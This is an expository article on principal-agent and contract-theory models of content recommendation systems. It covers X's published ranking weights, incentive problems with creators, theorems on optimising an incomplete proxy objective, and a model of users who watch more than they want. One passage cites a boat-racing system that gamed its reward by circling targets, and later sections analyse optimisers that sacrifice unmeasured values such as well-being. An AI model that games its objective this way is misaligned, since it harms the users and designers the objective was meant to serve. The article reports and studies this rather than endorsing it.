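# Principal-agent models of content recommendation systems

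## Principals, agents and recommender systems

A content recommendation system is software that chooses which posts, videos, songs or articles a person sees, and in what order. The company that runs it, the platform, connects users, creators who make the content, and advertisers who pay for some of the users' attention. The interests of the platform and these groups only partly overlap. For example, a user may want twenty minutes of news before bed, while the platform earns more if the user stays for an hour.

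Economists study such relationships with principal-agent models. An agent is a party that acts on behalf of another, the principal, or on terms that the principal sets. Problems can arise when the two have different aims or information, as with a client and a lawyer, or shareholders and a chief executive. In recommender systems, these models help show when a platform that maximises engagement (recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time and likes) also serves its users, and when it harms them.

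### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Most large recommenders work in stages. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example in detail. When a member opens the LinkedIn feed, the software retrieves candidate posts from several sources. A ranking model then predicts how likely the member is to take various actions on each post, including a "long dwell" (staying on the post beyond a set time) and a "contribution" (a like, comment or share). The system combines these predictions, using weights, into a ranking score for each post. It sorts the posts by score and applies some business rules to the result. LinkedIn retrains the model every day on new data about how members respond.

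X, the social network, follows the same pattern in its "For You" feed. The company released the code in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The documentation from X (2026) lists fifteen actions that the model predicts, and gives the score as a sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. In a made-up example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A more contentious post, with a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24, so it ranks higher. If the platform cut the weight on replies to 5, the order would reverse.

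Some newer systems do not score each item separately. In one version of the design in *TGR* (2026), a single model generates the whole ordered list, and engineers optimise it for feedback on the list as a whole, such as watch time, time in the app and satisfaction. The engineers still need a target that they can compute.

User utility, meaning how much users gain from content by their own considered judgement, is hard to compute, and platforms rarely observe it. X's model predicts whether a user will mark a post "not interested", which is fairly close to a judgement, but most of the other signals only record what users do. LinkedIn's engineers judged their new ranking model chiefly by time spent, which rose 2.10%, and by likes, comments and reshares, which rose 3.52%. These increases may well reflect a better feed, but both measures would also rise if the feed had only become harder to leave.

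### The principal-agent problem

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, sets out the basic model. An agent chooses a level of effort e, at a private cost c(e). The effort and some luck together produce an outcome x, which belongs to the principal. The principal sees x but cannot see e, and so can only promise pay that depends on the outcome, s(x). The principal looks for the pay scheme and the effort level that

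maximise E[x − s(x) | e]

subject to two conditions:

- A(e) ≥ A(e′) for every other effort level e′
- A(e) ≥ U

Here E means the expected value, and A(e) is the agent's expected gain from effort e, which is the expected utility of the pay minus the cost c(e). U is the utility the agent expects from the best alternative. The first condition, incentive compatibility, means that under the pay scheme the agent does best by choosing the effort the principal intends. The second, the participation constraint, means that the agent must expect to gain at least U from the deal.

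*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example of how hidden effort can reduce what a principal earns. Suppose a brand, the principal, hires an influencer, the agent, to promote a product. Doing nothing costs the influencer nothing and earns the brand nothing. Moderate effort costs 1 and earns the brand either 1 or 7 with equal probability, so 4 on average. High effort costs 2 and earns 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise, so 6 on average. If the brand could observe effort, it would pay 2 for high effort and keep 4. If it sees only the result, it does best to pay 3 when the result is 7 and nothing otherwise. The influencer then expects to gain 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 from high effort and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 from moderate effort, and so is just willing to choose high effort. The brand keeps 3.5 on average, losing 0.5 because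 it cannot observe the effort and cannot charge the influencer for a bad result.

Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. Hidden information, or adverse selection, concerns what the agent knows before the deal. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) gives the example of a job applicant who knows their own skills better than the hiring committee does. Both problems occur in recommender systems. A platform does not see how carefully a creator checked the facts in a video, and it does not know what a well-checked video would have cost that creator to make.

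### Paying for quality and getting bait

The influencer had one task and chose only how much of it to do, but most work has several parts, some easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay encourages teachers to drill what the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The paper proves that a fixed wage with no performance pay can be the best contract in a related case, where a building contractor divides attention between punctuality, which the client can measure, and care, which the client cannot measure and without which the job is worthless. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for many hobbyists who post online but less so for a studio with a payroll.

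A version with creators takes only a few lines. A creator chooses an amount of quality q and an amount of bait b, such as a misleading headline or a manufactured cliffhanger. Producing them costs (q² + b²)/2. Both attract engagement, and the platform, which records only the total, pays α for each unit of it. The creator therefore maximises

α(q + b) − (q² + b²)/2.

One more unit of quality earns the creator α and costs q, so the creator stops at q = α. The same reasoning gives b = α. If users value quality as much as they dislike bait, so that a user gains q − b, that gain is zero for any α. If the platform doubles its rate from 1 to 2, recorded engagement doubles from 2 to 4 and the creator's profit rises from 1 to 4, but the user's gain stays at zero.

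The platform has no reason to stop, though. If advertisers pay it p for each unit of engagement, its profit is 2α(p − α), which is largest at α = p/2. With p = 1, it pays creators half of its revenue and keeps 0.5, each creator receives 0.25, and the platform's metrics look healthy. If we leave out the advertising money and count only users and creators, the best α is zero, because the work costs α² and benefits no user.

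The exact zero depends on the assumption that quality and bait cost the same to produce. If bait costs half as much, the creator makes twice as much of it and the user's gain becomes −α, so stronger incentives harm the user. If bait costs twice as much as quality, the user gains α/2 and stronger incentives help. The result also depends on bait being harmful. Holmström works through a nearly identical case in which the second activity is useless to the principal but harmless. Some performance pay is then worth having, though less than full-strength pay (with the costs used here, the best α would be one half). Whether paying for engagement is worthwhile in this model therefore depends on how much bait costs to produce and how much users mind it. These are matters of fact and will differ between, say, cooking videos and political commentary.

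The creator in the example faces no uncertainty. The problem arises only because one number mixes two activities. The platform can try to measure quality separately, forbid the worst bait, or weaken the incentive on the number it has. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo as a warning against leaving a strong incentive in place. The bank pressed branch managers to sell more products to existing customers, and some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

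### Who acts for whom

The platform was the principal in the example, but in other models it is the agent. "Agent" can also refer to software or to the person watching. The table lists four common arrangements.

| Principal | Agent | Hidden from the principal | What the agent maximises | A model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Platform | How the platform sets the ranking score, and which posts it left out | Engagement, and revenue through it | A user with an impulsive and a reflective side, whose clicks the platform takes for considered wishes |
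| Designer | Ranking algorithm | How the trained system will behave in cases that nobody foresaw | The objective that the designer wrote down | The objective as an incomplete contract |
| Platform | Creators | Effort, skill and production costs | Exposure or income, less costs | Creators who choose what kind of content to make, given where the recommender sends attention |
| Platform | Viewer | Tastes, and what else the viewer could be doing | The viewer's own enjoyment, less the time it takes | A viewer who decides after each item whether to stay |

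What counts as a failure depends on who is designated as the principal. If the user is the principal, a session that runs an hour longer than the user intended means the platform has served its principal badly, but the extra hour is a success if the platform is the principal.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) analyzes the relationship between a platform and its creators, starting from a deliberately unrealistic benchmark in which the recommender has perfect information about every user's tastes, can make any creator produce anything, and maximizes only total user utility. Users and items are points in a space of tastes, and the recommender changes what creators make until items fit users' tastes as well as possible. Real platforms can't dictate what creators make, because creators have their own skills, costs and ambitions. Each side also lacks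 information that the other has. Creators know more about their own abilities, while the platform has data on the tastes of its whole audience, of which any one creator meets only a small part. Exposure, the attention that the recommender sends to a creator, therefore serves as both a reward and a hint about what to make next.

Advertisers come first in this chain because most of the money starts with them. Burke and Abdollahpouri (2017) point out in *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* that many platforms charge one side and let the other in cheaply or free. Diners, for example, book through the restaurant site OpenTable for free, while restaurants pay for each reservation. On an advertising-funded feed, users get in free, and the advertiser is a principal who pays the platform to deliver their attention. The platform in turn rewards creators for attracting it. X's code includes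 a module that places advertisements among the posts and tracks whether the content is safe for brands. Advertisers can therefore restrain a platform's pursuit of viewing time as well as encourage it, since they want the right audience in a suitable setting, and viewing time alone guarantees neither.

### Software signs no contract

The economic vocabulary fits people and companies well, but it fits the ranking algorithm less well. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats the objective that a designer gives an AI system as an incomplete contract because, like an employment contract, it never covers every contingency. In the paper's example, OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points in a boat-racing game. The system scored highly by circling around the targets and never finished the race.

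Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe the limits of the comparison. A human agent has their own interests and needs a reason to put the principal's first, whereas software has only the objective its designers give it. Designers do not negotiate with a ranking model, and it has no outside options, so the participation constraint does not apply and nobody has to compensate the model for effort. Human workers also use common sense to fill gaps in a contract. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because they know that breaking it would have consequences. A ranking model that optimizes predicted clicks has no such common sense with which to fill gaps in its objective.

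LaCroix nevertheless holds that the two problems have the same formal structure. That is defensible for information, since designers often cannot tell what a complex model will do, but less convincing for incentives. When people say that a recommendation algorithm "wants" attention, they are describing an objective that a company chose, possibly for its own reasons.

### Conflicting aims and bad measurement

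In his lecture slides, Holmström lists two difficulties in any principal-agent relationship: the parties' preferences differ, and performance is hard to measure. It is useful to distinguish the two in recommender systems. A platform's aims may conflict with its users' if it knows that they regret their late-night viewing but queues up another video anyway for the advertising revenue. Another platform may sincerely want its users to be well informed but measure this poorly, using only reading time, and so promote confusing articles that people have to read twice. A good user survey would help the second platform's users but not the first's.

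LaCroix argues that information asymmetry is more fundamental than conflict of interest. If the principal knew everything the agent knew, the principal could write a contract that forced the right behaviour, so conflict alone would do no damage. Failure can also occur without any conflict. In a game where one player picks a number and both win if the other guesses it, the players want the same thing but will usually lose. A recommender facing a new user is in much the same position as the guesser.

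The second half of that argument applies to recommenders better than the first. The claim that conflict is harmless under full information assumes that the principal can dictate terms, and LaCroix grants that this claim belongs to an idealised model. A user who had read all the ranking code and knew exactly which posts the platform had held back could still do little more than adjust some settings or leave. A conflict of aims between users and platforms can therefore do harm even when users have full information.

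The two failures are hard to tell apart from outside because both produce a feed with high engagement and disappointed users. They are easier to distinguish when a better measure of user utility becomes available but using it would cost the platform money. A platform whose only problem was poor measurement has strong reason to adopt the better measure.

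## The ranking score and what it leaves out

The weights in a platform's ranking score are the clearest evidence of what it maximises, but most platforms keep them private. X published its working weights and the production code of its ranking model on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X's earlier releases had contained mostly demonstration code.

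### The weights at X

X's score is still the weighted sum described earlier, but it now covers about sixty predicted responses, compared with fifteen in the January documentation. The table gives the main weights in the August code, as reported in Hutchinson (2026), *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, Antipov's article and the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

| Predicted response | Weight |
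|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Following a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

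The size of a weight means little on its own, because rare actions need large weights to have any effect. After the release, a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 ÷ 0.5 = 468. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct it. Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will take that action, and the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. So on average, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

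A small weight can matter when the predicted value it multiplies is large. Viewing time has a weight of only 0.004 per second, but if the prediction enters the sum in seconds, a predicted half-minute view adds 0.12 to a post's score, compared with 0.025 for a 5% chance of a like.

X then adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. A further step swaps some high-scoring posts for ones that differ more from their neighbours. These corrections are needed because the sum rates each post separately, and a feed of excellent posts can still be dull if one person wrote them all.

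Outsiders can read the weights but cannot recompute a given post's score for a given person. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary on the January release from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, noted that the training data and the final model were missing. The August release added the training code, but with synthetic data for people who want to experiment.

### How platforms change the weights

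The best-known change of this kind came in January 2018, when Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends, over passive viewing. Mark Zuckerberg warned that people would probably spend less time on the site. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like then counted for one point, an emoji reaction for five and a substantial comment for thirty. Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties had begun to write angrier posts. Counting comments does not show whether the interaction was meaningful.

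Twitter (now X) used similar priorities when it first published its formula in 2023. A like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis from New York University's CSMaP research centre, quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who thought the formula very similar to Facebook's. By August 2026 a like was still worth half a repost, but a reply was worth only five reposts. The 2023 and 2026 values are only roughly comparable, because X had also replaced the model that makes the predictions.

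Platforms adjust their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* pointed out in 2023, and X did so repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. By about the start of December, it had moved the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, and the weight on a like had also risen, to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79, although it rose relative to replies between people who follow each other, which carried a weight of 20 throughout.

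X has also begun to label posts that press people to reply, share or click. X says its ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with the reply label, though Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule was already in force. In the earlier example of a creator who divides effort between quality and bait, this means rewarding only quality. The rule works to the extent that the labels correctly separate questions that invite replies from questions that bait people into replying.

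### Where revenue and retention enter

None of the weights in the table is a sum of money. X's advertising module runs after the ranking, and may reorder the posts so that each advertisement has suitable neighbours. The ranking score affects revenue indirectly. Roughly,

revenue per user = visits × posts seen per visit × advertisements per post × price per advertisement

A more engaging feed increases the number of posts people see per visit. Its effect on the number of visits depends on retention, or whether people keep coming back. A platform can't observe future visits when it ranks posts, so it has to use predicted engagement as a proxy.

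Revenue in a short trial can be a poor guide to long-run revenue. Suppose that a user who visits today returns tomorrow with probability r, and that anyone who skips a day never comes back. The expected number of visits is 1/(1 − r), which is 20 when r = 0.95. A new ranking formula earns 20% more per visit but lowers r to 0.93. Expected visits fall to 14.3, which earn as much as 17.1 visits did under the old formula, so the company loses 14% of its revenue. In a two-week trial, however, users average 10.2 visits under the old formula and 9.1 under the new one, and those 9.1 visits earn as much as 10.9 did before. The trial shows a revenue gain of nearly 7%, so a company that relied on it would adopt a formula that lowers its long-run revenue.

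### Signals as measurements

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) treat the choice of signals as a measurement problem, like a psychologist's problem of estimating anxiety from a questionnaire. Clicks, likes and replies are evidence of a post's hidden value to a user, and some are better evidence than others. A designer must therefore decide what "value" should mean, estimate how each behaviour relates to it, and check whether the resulting measure makes sense. Using Twitter data, they started from a rare signal with a fairly clear meaning, the request to "see less often" content of some kind, and used it to infer what more ambiguous behaviour indicated.

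A hypothetical example shows how inferring value from behavior differs from picking weights by hand. Suppose a user values half of the posts in a feed. The user likes 10% of the valued posts and 2% of the others, and replies to 2% of each group, sometimes in thanks and sometimes in anger. A like then raises the probability that the user valued the post from 50% to 83%, while a reply leaves it at 50%. A measure of value to this user should therefore give replies no weight, however much effort they take.

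X may still have good reasons to reward replies, since every reply gives other people something to read. But the score is a single sum, so it combines this benefit to the network with the benefit to the person whose feed it is. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, likewise trace the problem to tensions within engagement.

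Choosing better behaviours to predict can help. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that X was building models to better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will read it to the end (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). X has not explained how much these predictions will count in the ranking. Finishing an article is probably better evidence of value than opening it, though people also finish articles they wish they had skipped.

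### Why objectives stay incomplete

The ranking score will leave something out, however good its measures become. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reasons contracts have gaps with the reasons AI objectives do.

Some gaps in a ranking score exist because its designers overlooked something. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said in July 2026 that the algorithm had been missing data on "mutuals", people who follow each other, and that replies felt like a battleground among strangers as a result. X then corrected the omission (Ammon News, *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground*, 2026). Other gaps are known but too expensive to fill, or no technique exists to fill them, much as a contract cannot usefully include a term that no court could verify. Companies also leave some gaps on purpose and expect to revise the score once they know more, as X appears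 to do with its weights.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect objectives to be incomplete and work out how to do well with them anyway. How well they do depends on what happens to the things the objective omits. A platform that ignores diversity might leave diversity roughly unchanged or might destroy it.

### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the state of the world as a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). The principal's utility, U(s), increases whenever any attribute increases. Resources are limited, so only states with R(s) ≤ 0 are possible. R also increases with every attribute, which means that raising any attribute uses up some of the available resources. Each attribute k cannot fall below a floor, b_k.

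The principal cannot change the state directly and relies on an optimiser. The optimiser maximises a proxy objective, an increasing function of only J of the L attributes, where J < L. Starting from the initial state, it moves through possible states until it can raise the proxy no further. The results apply to any algorithm that does this, whatever its other properties.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose diversity is missing from the proxy and the process stops with diversity still above its floor. The optimiser could then reduce diversity slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so that state was not final.

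This outcome is not always bad. If the floors are high enough, the gains elsewhere may outweigh the losses. Theorem 2 identifies when they cannot. Choose any level of utility u, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem u-costly if maximising the proxy fully must bring utility down to u or lower, and they prove that two statements are equivalent:

- For every u, the states that are possible and have a utility of at least u form a compact set.
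- For every u, every proxy of the kind described and every attribute missing from it, the problem is u-costly once that attribute's floor is low enough.

A set is compact if it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. In practice, this means a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u.

The proof uses the same exchange of attributes as Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. Slightly lowering an attribute missing from the proxy in that state makes room to raise one that the proxy includes. If the floor permits this, the new state has a higher proxy value than any state with utility of at least u. An optimiser that maximises the proxy must therefore end at a state with utility below u. Since u can be any number, the principal's final utility can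 be arbitrarily low.

Conversely, if the set is unbounded, some attribute can grow or shrink without limit while utility keeps returning to at least u. One can then construct a proxy and a path for the optimiser that never do lasting harm.

Diminishing returns are the most natural reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained by increasing it, divided by the resources that the increase uses:

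sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂R/∂sᵢ)

The set is compact if three conditions hold: utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, one more unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources, and each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

### A feed with four attributes

In one example, the designer of a content recommender cares about four things: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is their sum, U = A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designer decides to maximise A + B.

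Suppose the platform starts with a chronological feed at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. If the optimiser raises A and B equally, and C and D fall equally to make room, the feed goes through these states:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy, A + B | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
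| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The trade is good at first. When A is 1 and C is 7, giving up a small amount of C makes room for seven times as much A. The exchange rate worsens as A grows, and beyond (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, each further gain in A is smaller than the loss in C. The proxy keeps rising throughout, so a company that watched only revenue and engagement would not notice the harm.

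Most of the damage comes at the end of the optimisation. At (7, 7, 1, 1), users are as well off as they were with the chronological feed, and the proxy has reached 99% of its maximum. Gaining the last 1% lowers their utility from 16 to 14.1. In this example, a crude optimiser that stops slightly short of the maximum is much safer than one that reaches it.

The loss is also limited. Utility ends 1.9 below its starting point and 5.9 below its peak, and it can't fall further because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Removing this floor would not change the result. The constraint squares each value, so a well-being of −1 counts as much toward it as a well-being of 1, and the optimiser gains nothing by going below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as a case of Theorem 2, but the "arbitrarily bad" part of the theorem requires both a constraint that increases throughout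 and a sufficiently low floor.

For example, suppose the constraint is instead that e^A + e^B + e^C + e^D is at most 4, and attributes can be negative as well as positive. The best state is (0, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 0. If the optimiser lowers C and D to −1 each, A and B can rise to 0.49, and utility is −1.0. With C and D at −5, A and B reach 0.690 and utility is −8.6. With C and D at −10, A and B reach 0.693 and utility is −18.6. The proxy can never reach its upper limit of 1.386, so the optimiser keeps lowering diversity and well-being for ever smaller gains.

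Whether real attributes have lower bounds is an empirical question. Diversity probably has one, since a feed can't be less diverse than when it shows only one kind of post. It is harder to say how far a community's well-being can fall.

### Three remedies and their demands

If the optimiser can be made to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility, because nothing else has changed. In the example, with C and D fixed at 7, A² + B² cannot exceed 2, so A and B are already as high as they can go and the feed stays at (1, 1, 7, 7). The rule therefore prevents the harm, but it also prevents the improvement in utility from 16 to 20.

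It is also hard to apply. X's step for mixing dissimilar posts protects one kind of diversity, because software can measure how alike two posts are. No comparable step exists for an attribute that nobody can measure, and community well-being was left out of the proxy because it is hard to measure.

Another remedy is to change the proxy from time to time. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an optimiser might destroy a great deal of diversity for a minute increase in revenue before anyone could react. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which reduces an attribute missing from the proxy only when that allows an increase in one the proxy includes. Under this assumption, they use Theorem 3 to recommend putting the J attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy. As long as the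 state does not move too far, the optimiser then reduces attributes that matter less at the margin to increase those that matter more, so utility rises.

In the feed example, each attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At (1, 1, 7, 7), it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so A + B is the right proxy to start with. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop. If the feed overshoots to (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivities, and the designer should switch to C + D.

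For a platform, this means knowing how much its users would gain from a little more of each attribute, including those outside the proxy, and reviewing the objective before the feed has changed much. X revised its penalty for unwanted posts every few weeks in the autumn of 2026, which may well be often enough. But frequent reviews do not help if the reviewers look only at engagement. They would have had reason to continue based on every result in the proxy column of the table.

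Updating can also stall. If the proxy can include only two attributes, the guarantee no longer holds when the three most sensitive attributes are tied, as at (3, 3, 3, 8.54), where utility is 17.5, well below 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining both remedies. At each step, the proxy contains only the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser holds the others constant. From (3, 3, 3, 8.54), it first balances revenue against well-being and reaches (6.40, 3, 3, 6.40), with a utility of 18.8. It then balances revenue against engagement quality, reaching (5, 5, 3, 6.40) and a utility of 19.4. Finally, it balances diversity against well-being, reaching (5, 5, 5, 5) and a utility of 20.

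Given diminishing returns in utility and rising resource costs, this procedure always leads to the best possible state, but it also requires the most information. In two of the three steps, the proxy had to include community well-being, so a platform that cannot measure well-being cannot carry out those steps. The proof is most useful as an argument for funding measurement.

All three remedies also assume that whoever chooses the proxy wants U to be high. A company that cares only about advertising revenue has not made a mistake by leaving out diversity, and it has no reason to adopt any of them.

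### Whether attributes must compete

The theorems depend on the assumption that increasing one attribute leaves less room for the others. This is plausible for a well-tuned feed. Screen space and users' time are limited, so showing one post means leaving out another.

Many feeds are not well tuned, however, and a better model can then make gains without sacrificing anything. Suppose the chronological feed is full of spam and duplicates and starts at (1, 1, 3, 3), which uses only 20 of the 100 units of room. An optimiser that uses the spare room first can raise A and B to 6.40 each without changing diversity or well-being, and utility rises from 8 to 18.8. After that, it starts to lower C and D. Even if it continues until both reach zero, utility is 14.1, still well above the initial 8. Users of a bad feed can therefore gain from engagement ranking that would harm users of a good one.

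Attributes may also support each other. A post that starts a friendly discussion could improve both engagement quality and community well-being. If the two were always equal (D = B), reducing well-being would also lower the proxy. Fully maximising A + B would then give A = 8.16 and B = D = 4.08, with a utility of 16.3 instead of 14.1. Diversity would still fall to zero (C = 0) because the proxy does not depend on it.

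The case for treating attributes as competing is stronger when the proxy rewards behaviour that has little to do with value, such as replies written in anger. A proxy made of better signals leaves out fewer attributes, so Milli, Belli and Hardt's measurement problem is worth taking seriously even if nobody can solve it completely.

### Whether departing users act as a brake

The model has no participation constraint, so users cannot leave however bad the feed becomes, whereas real users can close the app. Suppose they would leave if their utility fell below 16, the value of a chronological feed elsewhere. An optimiser that has to keep them would stop at (7, 7, 1, 1), where they are just willing to stay. If a rival offered them 18, the optimiser would stop at about (6.7, 6.7, 2.3, 2.3). The threat of leaving limits the harm, but it guarantees users only the value of their best alternative,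 which in both cases is less than the 20 that was possible. If their best alternative were worth only 12, the threat would have no effect, since even full optimisation leaves them with 14.1.

The possibility that users will leave also weakens Theorem 1. The proof requires that the optimiser can reduce diversity without reducing the proxy. If bored users leave, a drop in diversity lowers advertising revenue, so the proxy depends on diversity even though the formula omits it. In principle, a company that maximised revenue over many years would protect every attribute whose loss would make users leave.

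In practice this protection is unreliable, because both users and the company have to notice the problem. Users who never see the posts that a feed left out may not realise anything is missing. The company can miss the problem too. In the two-week trial example, people were leaving faster from the first day, but the results still favoured the new formula.

Retention does the least to protect things users have in common, such as a community. A user whose angry posts make a community worse for everyone else may enjoy the feed and visit every day. Some of the people harmed may stay because their friends are there, and others may not use the platform at all.

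## Users who watch more than they want

The threat of leaving protects users only if their decisions to stay reflect what they want. Economists usually assume that they do. Under this assumption, called revealed preference, someone who chooses to watch another video must value it more than anything else they could be doing, so a platform can treat a longer session as a sign of a happier user. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform can fail its users even if it ignores advertising revenue and aims only to make them happy, because it infers what they want from what they do.

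They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right, but the host can't tell from an empty bowl alone whether the guest wants more.

### Two systems in one user

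The model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and compares staying on the platform with other uses of the time. The names come from psychology, but the model assumes only this difference between the two systems. "Utility" here means system 2's utility.

The user sees a stream of items, one after another. Four quantities determine what happens:

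- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W, the outside option, is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q, the span, is the chance after each item that system 2 wants to go on. Once its interest ends, further items in that session are worth nothing to it.
- p, the moreishness, is the chance after each item that system 1 carries on to the next one, whatever system 2 wants.

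System 2 can end the session only when system 1 doesn't react. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing how system 1 behaves. Economists call a user with this foresight sophisticated.

### From wanted items to unwanted ones

A session has two phases. In the wanted phase, system 2 is still interested. Its interest ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item adds v and subtracts W, so the phase is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) on average.

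In the unwanted phase, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going. This phase may have no items at all, because system 1 may fail to react to the last item that system 2 wanted. Its average length is therefore p/(1 − p). Each item brings nothing and still costs W, so the phase subtracts pW/(1 − p). Adding the two phases gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

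If the expected utility is negative, system 2 does not open the app, and both numbers are zero. The table shows what happens as moreishness rises when W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness, p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

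If a platform raised p step by step, sessions would lengthen by half and then stop altogether as the user goes "cold turkey". Just before that point, the user is both the most engaged and the closest to deleting the account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever v exceeds W and only p can change, the value of p that gives the longest sessions leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero.

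The sudden loss of interest is a simplification. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyze a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, and find that users behave in much the same way.

### Three ways to lengthen a session

Engineers cannot set p, q and v directly. They choose observable features, such as the topic of a video or the pace of its editing, and each choice produces some combination of the three hidden quantities. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold. Changing a feature moves the feed along the manifold, and whether users gain depends on the direction.

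The paper gives three examples that all start from content with no moreishness. In one, the platform finds better content, so q and v rise together and p stays at zero. In another, only p rises, perhaps because each video now ends on a teaser for the next. Creators who compete for exposure may supply such teasers unprompted. In the third, p and v rise together, as they might with a good thriller, which is harder to put down and more enjoyable.

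The table applies these changes to the running example, on the assumption that v rises by 0.4 for each unit of p in the thriller case. The platform pushes each change until the average session reaches 14 items.

| Change | p | q | v | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Better content | 0 | 0.929 | 1.529 | 14 | 7.4 |
| More moreish and more enjoyable | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.82 | 14 | 4.2 |
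| Only more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 14 | 1 |

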